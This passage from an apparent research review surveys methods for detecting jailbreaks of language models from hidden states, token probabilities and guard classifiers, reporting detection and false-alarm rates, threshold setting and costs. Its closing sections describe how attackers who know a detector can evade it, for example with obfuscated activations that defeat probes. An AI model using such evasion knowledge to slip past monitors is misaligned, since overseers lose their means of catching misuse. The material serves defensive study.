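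Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, also measure the distance to the nearer of two clusters, but in the chat model and with far fewer coordinates. They start from the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmless and harmful prompts. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one such direction and that GCG's adversarial suffixes suppress it. The detector computes the cosine similarity between this direction and the prompt's hidden states for the last five tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. They fit one Gaussian to these numbers for 100 harmless prompts and another for 100 harmful ones, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage.

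Using two clusters helps detect prompts that fall between them. Suppose each prompt has a single similarity score, with harmless prompts around 0.2 and harmful ones around −0.3, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jailbreak that only partly suppresses the signal of harm might score −0.05. The detector would flag it because it is five standard deviations from the mean of either group, whereas a detector that simply ranked prompts from harmless to harmful would place it in the middle.

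Derya and Sunar tested the detector on Llama 3 8B with 50 prompts from each of nine established attacks, at a target false positive rate of 5%. It caught every prompt from five of the attacks, including Zulu translation and Base64 encoding, and 96% of the prompts from a sixth. It caught 88% of the GCG prompts, 72% of the AutoDAN prompts and 58% of PAIR's fluent jailbreaks. Fluent attacks can therefore be hard to detect by hidden-state distance as well as by perplexity.

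Tightening the threshold to lower the false positive rate from 5% to 1% also reduced detection from 100% to 81% against a modified version of GCG that had inspired the detector's design. The harmless test prompts came from one collection of everyday instructions, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag a long document or a page of code.

### Distance as the reply is written

A jailbreak may look normal until the model starts to answer it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *TrajGuard* that the hidden states for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for benign prompts at the end of the prompt, then moved toward those for harmful requests during the reply. This shift happened almost immediately on Vicuna-7B but took more than 37 tokens on Llama-2-7B.

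Their detector, also called TrajGuard, fits one Gaussian to 8,000 benign instructions and another to 10,000 harmful ones at each of eight layers. It uses PCA to reduce the hidden states to 64 coordinates and applies shrinkage. At each token of the reply, it subtracts the MD from the harmful group from the MD from the benign group, so a high value means that the reply is moving toward harmful territory. It averages this value over the last eight tokens, leaving out extremes, and over the eight layers. It then updates a running score:

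new score = 0.8 × old score + 0.2 × current average.

The detector raises an alarm when the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the score starts at 0. A single average of 8 raises the score to only 1.6. Six averages of 4 in a row raise it to 0.80, 1.44, 1.95, 2.36, 2.69 and 2.95, which triggers an alarm at the sixth token. The alarm pauses the reply while a judge reads the prompt and the unfinished reply and decides whether to stop it. By default, the judge is the same chat model with different instructions.

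TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B. Most interceptions came after 18 to 33 tokens, but the average was about 86 tokens for DeepInception, an attack that hides the request inside nested fictional scenes.

Much of the accuracy on benign prompts comes from the judge. Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on Vicuna-7B, using everyday instructions and XSTest, a collection of safe prompts that sound dangerous:

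| Version | Increase in false positive rate | Added time per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0 point | 750 ms |
| Both | 1.0 point | 190 ms |

These are increases over the rate without any defense, which was already 37% on XSTest, presumably because Vicuna refuses many of those prompts itself. Distance alone is a poor detector here, but it saves about three quarters of the judge's time. The distance check triggered the judge 0.06 times per prompt on everyday instructions and 0.47 times on XSTest, so it triggers far more often on harmless prompts about alarming subjects. By this stage, the distance also depends less on how unusual the prompt is and more on whether the reply resembles harmful text.

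### The choice of layer

Of the detectors described so far, AdaptiveGuard uses one late layer, Derya and Sunar's uses layers 18, 25 and 32, and TrajGuard uses eight layers chosen separately for each model. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that relying on any single layer is brittle because the most informative layer varies between models and even between prompts to the same model.

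They attribute this to the two parts of a jailbreak, a harmful request and a wrapping that gets the model to comply. Different layers may respond more strongly to one or the other. In their AutoDAN example, the jailbreaks were closer to harmful prompts around layers 16 to 20 but drifted toward benign ones after about layer 22. A detector that examined only a late layer could therefore misclassify them as benign.

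The detector Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At every layer, it ranks the 1,600 reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. The average is 5.5 if the ten nearest prompts are all benign, and 25.5 if the 20 nearest are all harmful and the next ten are benign. An isolation forest then flags prompts whose sequence of averages across the layers is unlike those of benign prompts. This method identifies outliers by how few random splits it takes to separate them from the other data.

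Ranks don't change if all the distances at a layer double, which makes layers easier to compare. But the ranks still depend on how the detector measures distance within each layer, so an arbitrary choice of coordinates can still affect them.

On Llama-2-7B, MTK detected 95% of GCG attacks. It wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods. Its average AUROC across ten attacks was 0.94.

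Results from two single-layer detectors only partly support the case against using a single layer. HSF, which uses the last layer, caught 38% of the GCG attacks and flagged 32% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. SaP, which uses a layer chosen for its relevance to safety, caught 73% and flagged only 3%. Both detectors also differ from MTK in their features and classifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using every layer. MTK also had the advantage that harmless prompts with alarming words made up a quarter of its benign reference set. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other two detectors' training data, false alarms fell, but detection also fell, to 23% for HSF and 41% for SaP.

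### Learning from harmful requests and attacks

None of these detectors relies on distance from benign prompts alone. The table shows what data each one uses. It also includes SALLIE and ALERT, which classify prompts by comparing them with labeled examples.

| Detector | Benign examples | Plain harmful examples | Attack examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | 6,905 | 12,233 | 17,176 |
| Refusal-direction distance | 100 | 100 | None |
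| TrajGuard | 8,000 | 10,000 | A separate set, for choosing layers |
| MTK | 800 | 800 | None |
| ALERT | Yes | Yes | None in training |
| SALLIE | About 45,000 | Not a separate group | About 20,000 |

Some evidence favors plain MD. Derya and Sunar cite a result from MAAD, a benchmark for detecting misaligned behavior in language models, in which MD on hidden states was the strongest baseline overall across seven kinds of failure. This ranking doesn't show what share of failures MD detected, so it might still miss many. Misaligned behavior also covers more than adversarial prompts, so a method that detects it well may not detect jailbreaks equally well.

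Other evidence favors using harmful examples. Derya and Sunar also describe RCS, a detector for models that read both images and text. RCS compares a prompt's distance from benign data with its distance from malicious data, and it reportedly outperformed JailDAM, which models only benign inputs.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ALERT*, trained their detector to separate benign prompts from plain harmful requests and then tested it on jailbreaks. They found that the text wrapped around the harmful request in a jailbreak lay further from both kinds of training prompt than the request itself did. An MD detector would treat that distance as evidence of an attack, but ALERT gives the distant tokens less weight so that the harmful request stands out.

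ALERT gives each token a weight proportional to exp(−distance), where the distance is from the average benign or harmful token. For three tokens at distances of 1, 1 and 4, the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. ALERT calculates one set of weights for each average and combines the two sets. It then classifies the weighted average of the tokens' features.

ALERT takes its features from the fourth layer, where the KL divergence between the distributions of hidden states for different kinds of prompt was close to its highest. It uses two vectors that the layer multiplies together when computing its hidden states. Using these vectors instead of the hidden states improved accuracy more than the weighting did. On AutoDAN prompts to Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 49% with ordinary hidden states from the fourth layer, about the same as guessing. It rose to 94% with the two vectors and 98% with weighting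 as well.

Lin and colleagues also tested Free Jailbreak Detection, the method based on first-token confidence. These are the average accuracies over three attacks and three datasets, with roughly equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts:

| Model | First-token confidence | ALERT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 76% | 96% |
| Vicuna 7B | 51% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 94% |

The internal features worked on all three models, while a rule based on confidence worked moderately well on one and hardly at all on the other two. ALERT's result is also evidence against the claim that relying on a single layer is always brittle. However, Lin and colleagues chose the layer using prompts from AutoDAN, one of the three test attacks, so ALERT's high accuracy on the other two is more convincing.

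SALLIE does learn from attacks. At each layer in a chosen range, it finds the 3 to 11 stored examples most similar to the new prompt (the number depends on the model) and calculates the share that are malicious. It then averages these shares over the layers. If three of five examples are malicious at one layer and four of five at the next, the average for those two layers is 0.7.

Azov and colleagues chose the settings and thresholds on a validation set, requiring a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. They then tested the detector on prompts from different sources, and its performance on text changed. Prompt injections are attacks that try to override the instructions an application has given its model.

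| Model | Attacks missed in validation | Jailbreaks missed in test | Injections missed in test | False positive rate in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4% | 20% | 25% | 6% |
| Phi 3.5 Vision | 3% | 39% | 32% | 0.5% |
| SmolVLM2 2.2B | 26% | 30% | 76% | 0.2% |

On Gemma, the false positive rate was about 60 times the limit. On Phi, the rate stayed low, but the share of missed attacks rose roughly tenfold. Even 20,000 attack examples don't guarantee good detection on a new source. When attacks were hidden in images, SALLIE on Gemma missed about 1% of the injections from one collection and all 140 from another. On Phi, it missed none from either collection.

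The best layers also varied by model and input type. For text, the first half of the network worked best on the validation data for Gemma and Phi, while the second half worked best for SmolVLM2. For images, Gemma's later layers worked best. This supports the claim by Zhang and colleagues that no fixed layer works for every model.

### Transfer between attack families

If every jailbreak moved the hidden states in the same direction, a detector trained on some attacks should catch the others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tested a related idea with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read hidden states, to predict from the last token of the prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed. They then trained new probes without one of the ten most successful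 methods and tested them on that method.

| Model | Accuracy on methods seen in training | Average accuracy on methods left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | At least 70% | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 80% | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Over 80% | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | Over 80% | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | At least 70% | 41–51% |

The ranges cover three types of probe, one linear and two nonlinear. Transfer was poor on every model except Ministral, and the nonlinear probes didn't reliably improve it. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, though they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes couldn't find.

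Some of the drop may come from the threshold rather than the features. No method succeeded more than 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. If each test on a left-out method included all 300 attempts, as the reported sample sizes suggest, a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. The actual probes were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, so they may have predicted success too often. An AUROC would show how well they still ranked successes above failures.

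Every prompt in the data was an attack, and the probes learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, whereas a detector has to separate attacks from benign prompts. Jailbreaks could succeed for different reasons and still share some feature that distinguishes them all from benign prompts.

Other results make a simple shared sign of that kind look unlikely. Single Pass Detection, when trained on GCG, caught none of AutoDAN's prompts, and SALLIE's performance varied greatly between collections of injections. However, the features that the probes found do affect models' behavior. When Kirch and colleagues adjusted the hidden states to make a nonlinear probe predict success, average compliance with plain harmful requests rose from 21% to 41%. Adjusting them the other way reduced it to 5%.

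Unlike a linear probe, MD doesn't require all attacks to lie in one direction. Suppose that benign prompts have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that a linear probe trained on suffix attacks flags any prompt whose first coordinate is above 2, while an MD detector flags any prompt whose distance is above 3.

| Prompt | Coordinates | Linear probe | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
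| Suffix attack | (4, 0) | Flagged | 4.0, flagged |
| Role-play attack | (−4, 0) | Passed | 4.0, flagged |
| Fluent attack | (0.5, 0.5) | Passed | 0.7, passed |
| Harmless question in Welsh | (0, 4) | Passed | 4.0, flagged |

MD detects the role-play attack without requiring examples of such attacks, which is the main argument for unsupervised distance. But it also flags the question in Welsh, because it doesn't distinguish differences that indicate an attack from those that don't, and it misses the attack that resembles a benign prompt.

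Adding coordinates makes the distance less sensitive. For Gaussian data with d coordinates, the squared MD of benign prompts has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). An attack that shifts one coordinate by four of that coordinate's standard deviations adds 16 to the squared distance on average, however many coordinates there are:

| Coordinates | Mean squared MD, benign | Standard deviation | Effect of the attack, in standard deviations |
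|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| 64 | 64 | 11.3 | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 90.5 | 0.2 |

A probe on the right coordinate could detect a shift of four standard deviations, but the same shift would barely change MD over all 4,096 coordinates, even with a perfect estimate of the covariance. Unsupervised distance therefore works best when an attack changes many coordinates or when someone has already selected the relevant ones. Selecting them brings back some of the dependence on known attacks. Derya and Sunar chose their 15 numbers because they knew that some jailbreaks suppress refusal, and their detector caught every Base64 prompt but missed 42% of PAIR's.

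## Thresholds, false alarms and informed attackers in deployment

Most tests of these detectors use roughly as many attacks as benign prompts. Attacks are rare in real traffic, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones.

Suppose a chat service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. A detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 900 of the attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 benign prompts, so about 8% of the flagged prompts are attacks. On Vicuna-13B, Candogan and colleagues detected 93.7% of attacks with a false positive rate of about 12%. At those rates, their detector would flag 937 attacks and about 120,000 benign prompts, so fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be attacks.

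The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common attacks are:

| Attacks as a share of all prompts | Correct alarms at 90% detection, 1% false positives | Correct alarms at 93.7% detection, 12% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 89% |
| 4.2% | 80% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.8% |

The first row gives the result of a balanced test. The second uses the share of attacks in a stream of traffic that Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated. They chose this share because logs from real services typically contain 3% to 10% toxic and unsafe inputs. But most unsafe inputs are probably plain requests, so the share with an adversarial suffix is likely much smaller.

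A high AUROC doesn't solve the problem. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% has an AUROC of 0.995, and it still produces the 8% in the last row. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 catches only about 30% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 10% at 0.1%. These figures assume that the scores of attacks and benign prompts follow bell curves of equal width.

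In the example, a detector that catches 90% of attacks needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be correct. Few tests include enough benign prompts to measure a rate that low. On Llama2-7B, Candogan and colleagues' detector flagged 99.8% of attacks and one of 2,400 benign prompts, which suggests that about 70% of its alarms would be correct. But because there was only one false alarm, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate is wide, from about 0.001% to 0.23%. At the upper end, only 30% of the alarms would be correct.

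False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose an operator suspends anyone whose prompts trigger three alarms in a day. A user who sends 20 prompts, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 0.1% chance of suspension. If the user sends the same number of prompts in a language with a 30% false alarm rate, the chance is about 96%. The overall false positive rate can still be close to 1% if few users write in that language.

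### Setting the threshold

Operators can set a threshold without knowing what future attacks will look like. They score benign prompts that were not used to build the detector, then set the threshold so that the share scoring at or above it equals the false alarm rate they will accept. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest suspicion score.

Only ten prompts determine that threshold, so the false positive rate on new prompts from the same source could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. A target of 0.1% needs about 10,000 prompts for the same relative precision. A sample of 50, like the one used to set SENTRY's threshold, is too small for any target below 2%.

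A sample of real traffic resembles what the detector will process, but it may contain attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten. Suppose six of them are among the ten highest scores. An operator who assumes every prompt is benign and aims for a false positive rate of 0.1% will set the threshold to flag those ten prompts. Only four of them are benign, so the actual rate is about 0.04%, and the detector will miss more attacks than planned. Someone has to review the highest-scoring prompts before the operator uses them to set the threshold.

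### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold applies only to one mix of users and one configuration of the model. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of English prompts and 20% of Welsh ones. If 1% of prompts are in Welsh and the rest are in English, the overall false positive rate is 0.7%. If new users raise the Welsh share to 10%, the rate rises to 2.45%, even though the detector and the way each person writes haven't changed.

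The operator could equalize the false positive rates by setting a separate threshold for each language. But a looser threshold for Welsh would also let through more attacks written in Welsh, and attackers can choose which language to write in.

Changing the system prompt can have a similar effect. The running-sum detector by Alshaalan and Rodrigues takes its baseline from the entropy of the system prompt. Suppose the baseline is 2.0 with a spread of 0.5. User text with an entropy of 2.5 then adds 1 to the running sum at each token and reaches a threshold of 43.9 after 44 tokens. If the operator switches to a more predictable system prompt, with a baseline of 1.2 and a spread of 0.4, the same text adds 3.25 per token and triggers an alarm after 14 tokens.

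First-token confidence stops being informative if a new system prompt tells the model to begin every reply with "Thank you for contacting us", because the first token is then almost certain whatever the user asks.

Replacing the chat model can require more than a new threshold. The coordinates of one model's hidden states have no fixed relation to those of another's, so an operator who uses MD has to run the whole reference set through the new model and recompute the mean and covariance. Chen and colleagues list variation between model versions as a limitation of Free Jailbreak Detection, because versions differ in their sensitivity to the added instruction. Replacing the chat model doesn't affect perplexity computed with a separate scoring model.

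Counting alarms per day is an easy way to notice such changes. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is close to the false positive rate. A sudden rise could mean that benign traffic has changed or a wave of attacks has begun, and the operator has to read some of the flagged prompts to find out which. A new attack that the detector misses doesn't change the alarm rate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend periodic recalibration and checks of the false positive rate in different languages and subject areas.

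### Cost and access

All of these signals take little arithmetic to compute. Even MD with 4,096 coordinates takes about 17 million multiplications per prompt, while a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 billion for a single token. The signals differ mainly in what the operator must be able to read and how many extra times a model must run.

| Signal | What the operator needs | Extra model runs |
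|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | The highest probability at the first token of the reply | None |
| Single Pass Detection | The 50 highest probabilities at each of five tokens, and labeled attacks | None |
| Running sum of entropy | The full distribution at every token of the prompt | None |
| MD | Hidden states and a reference set | None |
| Perplexity under another model | The text of the prompt | One, of the scoring model |

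Candogan and colleagues compared their detector with several methods that run the model more often. SmoothLLM makes ten randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model refuses them. RA-LLM does something similar by deleting random parts of the prompt, and Self-Defense asks the model to judge its own reply. These are the results on Llama2-7B:

| Method | Model runs | Seconds per prompt | Instructions wrongly flagged | Factual questions wrongly flagged |
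|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Pass Detection | 1 | 0.23 | 0.25% | 0% |
| Perplexity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| Self-Defense | 2 | 1.3 | 31% | 20% |
| RA-LLM | 10 | 4.1 | 24% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM (swapping characters) | 10 | 19.7 | 58% | 91% |

The extra computation didn't reduce false alarms. The gap may be large partly because Llama 2 refuses many garbled prompts even when the original is harmless. Single Pass Detection also had an advantage because its training data included benign prompts from the same two collections as the test.

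Free Jailbreak Detection adds an instruction to every prompt, so it can change the replies that ordinary users receive. Chen and colleagues measured this change by semantic similarity, on which their method scored 0.74 and SmoothLLM 0.68. Some of the change may be harmless rewording, but an operator should check the quality of the replies as well as the time they take.

### Which probabilities providers reveal

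A company that runs an open model on its own computers can read every probability and hidden state, and so can the developer of a closed model. A business that pays to use someone else's model sees only what the service returns, which for the newest models often excludes log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to tokens.

OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells software developers to remove requests for log-probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so developers can't use log-probabilities to measure these models' confidence. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the restriction doesn't apply when they do.

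xAI no longer supports log-probabilities for Grok 4.20 and newer models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets customers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, and it lists both settings for log-probabilities as "Ignored". On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether their absence was a bug. A reply called it intended behavior and added that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them.

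Access to token probabilities can also disappear with little warning. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that the service had started rejecting requests that day from software that had been working. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and some later models returned a server error for requests for more than one. Later, one user's request for 20 worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version.

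xAI and Anthropic's compatibility interface silently ignore requests for probabilities instead of returning an error that would alert the operator. If the operator's software treats a missing probability as "not suspicious", the detector will pass every prompt, and the only symptom will be an absence of alarms.

Even a service that returns log-probabilities may not return enough of them. Single Pass Detection performed worse on Vicuna-13B when it had only five per token. The running sum of entropy requires next-token distributions throughout the prompt, but these services usually return log-probabilities only for the reply.

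An operator who can't see token probabilities could estimate first-token confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often each first token appears. If the true probability is 0.8, a hundred replies give an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.08. Repeated sampling would turn one of the signals that needs the least compute into one that needs the most. Alshaalan and Rodrigues mention it as a way to adapt their own detector but leave it as an open problem.

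### A first filter for a guard model

A signal that is too unreliable to block prompts may still be useful for choosing which ones to check further. In the example with one million prompts, the detector with a false positive rate of 12% would send about 121,000 prompts to a second check. A guard model that takes 0.55 seconds per prompt would need about 18 hours of computing time to check them, compared with 153 hours for all one million. The 120,000 innocent prompts among those flagged would take extra time to process instead of being blocked by the first detector.

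Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this arrangement with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They used a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of which were attacks. They ran Llama Guard on a prompt only if the running sum of entropy reached a threshold, and treated all other prompts as benign.

At the threshold with the best F1 score, the gate reduced the number of calls by 22.3% for the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% for the second. Looser requirements saved more:

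| Arrangement | Calls saved | Detection rate | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version alone | 0% | 85% | 77% |
| First version with gate | 42.2% | 82% | 81% |
| Second version alone | 0% | 67% | 81% |
| Second version with gate | 33.8% | 65% | 81% |

For the first version, the larger saving meant missing roughly 20 more attacks. It also reduced false alarms from about 180 to 140, because a benign prompt now raised an alarm only if both detectors flagged it. The F1 score therefore stayed about the same, although an operator may care much more about missed attacks than about false alarms.

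These savings are modest given that almost 96% of the prompts were benign. A gate must pass nearly all attacks to the guard, so its threshold has to be low, and many benign prompts exceed it. Windowed perplexity did worse, saving 18.2% and 13.5% of calls at similar F1 scores, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues had deliberately filled the stream with high-perplexity benign prompts. They also seem to have picked the thresholds on the same stream they used to measure the savings, so the results could be worse on new traffic.

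An attack that the gate misses never reaches the guard, even if the guard would have easily recognized it. If the gate forwards 90% of attacks to the guard and the guard catches 85% of those, the combination catches 76.5%, less than the guard would alone. Under the rule that Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested, the combination flags only prompts that the guard alone would have flagged. Gating therefore can't extend coverage to attacks aimed at both the chat model and the guard, although they write in their conclusion that it does.

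To catch more attacks, an operator would have to flag a prompt when *either* detector flags it. If their errors were independent, the two detectors in the example would together catch 98.5% of attacks. But the guard would have to check every prompt that the lightweight detector passed, and the operator would have to handle false alarms from both.

Sending the guard a random sample of the prompts that the gate passed can reveal attacks that the gate missed, but only slowly. If the gate misses 100 attacks among a million prompts, a 1% sample will contain about one of them.

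### What developers deploy

The main developers' publications on jailbreak defenses from 2025 and early 2026 describe trained classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to screen prompts and replies, using synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers raised the model's refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running it by 23.7%.

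A successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The system also includes linear probes on the chat model's hidden states. It refused 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 in a million, compared with the 120,000 false alarms in the example based on Vicuna.

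Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) likewise combines probes with a language model used as a classifier. The work informed the probes Google uses in public versions of Gemini. The paper also reports that existing probes that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones, a form of drift that took both new probe designs and more varied training data to fix.

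None of the methods in the three papers relies on raw confidence or on distance from benign prompts. Probes use the same hidden states as MD, but they learn from labeled examples which differences indicate misuse. The gate in Anthropic's system does the same job as the running sum of entropy, but it is a classifier trained for that job.

### Attackers who know the score

An attacker who knows how a detector computes its score can search for a prompt that both gets the forbidden answer and looks normal to the detector. Chen and colleagues tested Free Jailbreak Detection on Vicuna-7B against attacks designed with the detector in mind:

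| What the attacker could use when building the attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The detector and Vicuna-7B itself | 0.48 |
| The detector and Llama 2 | 0.90 |
| The detector and Guanaco | 0.89 |

Against the fully informed attacker, the detector did no better than guessing. The other two results are even higher than its AUROC of 0.73 against ordinary GCG attacks on Vicuna-7B. The protection therefore probably comes from the difference between models, since a prompt that makes Llama 2 confident may not make Vicuna confident. The AUROC also doesn't measure how often the transferred attacks got a harmful answer, which matters because a failed attack does little damage.

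Chen and colleagues suggest that operators hide the detection method, and they argue that transferred attacks are the more common threat in practice. Hiding the method is reasonable for a model whose weights are secret, but it offers little protection for an open model, because anyone can download a copy and use it to develop an attack. Attackers can also learn something about a hidden detector from each blocked prompt. An operator who logs suspicious prompts for later review, instead of blocking them immediately, reveals less.

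Defenders can reply that a detector can be useful even if attackers can beat it. Each additional condition a prompt must meet leaves attackers fewer prompts to choose from, so an attack may take longer to find, succeed less often or produce a less useful answer. How much this helps depends on how far the condition conflicts with what the attacker already wants. Requiring high first-token confidence hardly conflicts with it, because many attacks already try to make the model as likely as possible to begin its answer with "Sure".

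Other conditions have been harder for attackers to meet. GCG failed when Candogan and colleagues also required it to imitate the model's output on benign prompts, but this result covers only one attack method on one model, and a better search might succeed. On text classifiers, attacks that continued past the decision boundary became easier to detect by perplexity. Evading one signal made the other more informative, which is an argument for combining them.

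Perplexity filters are less encouraging. Fluency may make an attack less effective, since few of AdvPrompter's readable jailbreaks worked on Llama 2, but many other fluent attacks evade the filters and still work well.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on hidden states. Attacks designed to evade the detectors defeated both probes and out-of-distribution detectors. Against probes trained to recognize harmful requests, they often reduced the detection rate from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. Having to keep the hidden states inconspicuous did little to prevent ordinary jailbreaks, but in a separate experiment it made the model worse at a complex task, writing database queries.

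Making jailbreaks harder to find also deters some attackers more than others. If each jailbreak works for only one request, doubling the search time doubles the time needed to get every forbidden answer. The deterrent is weaker when one jailbreak works for many requests, because a single attacker can do the search once and share the result.
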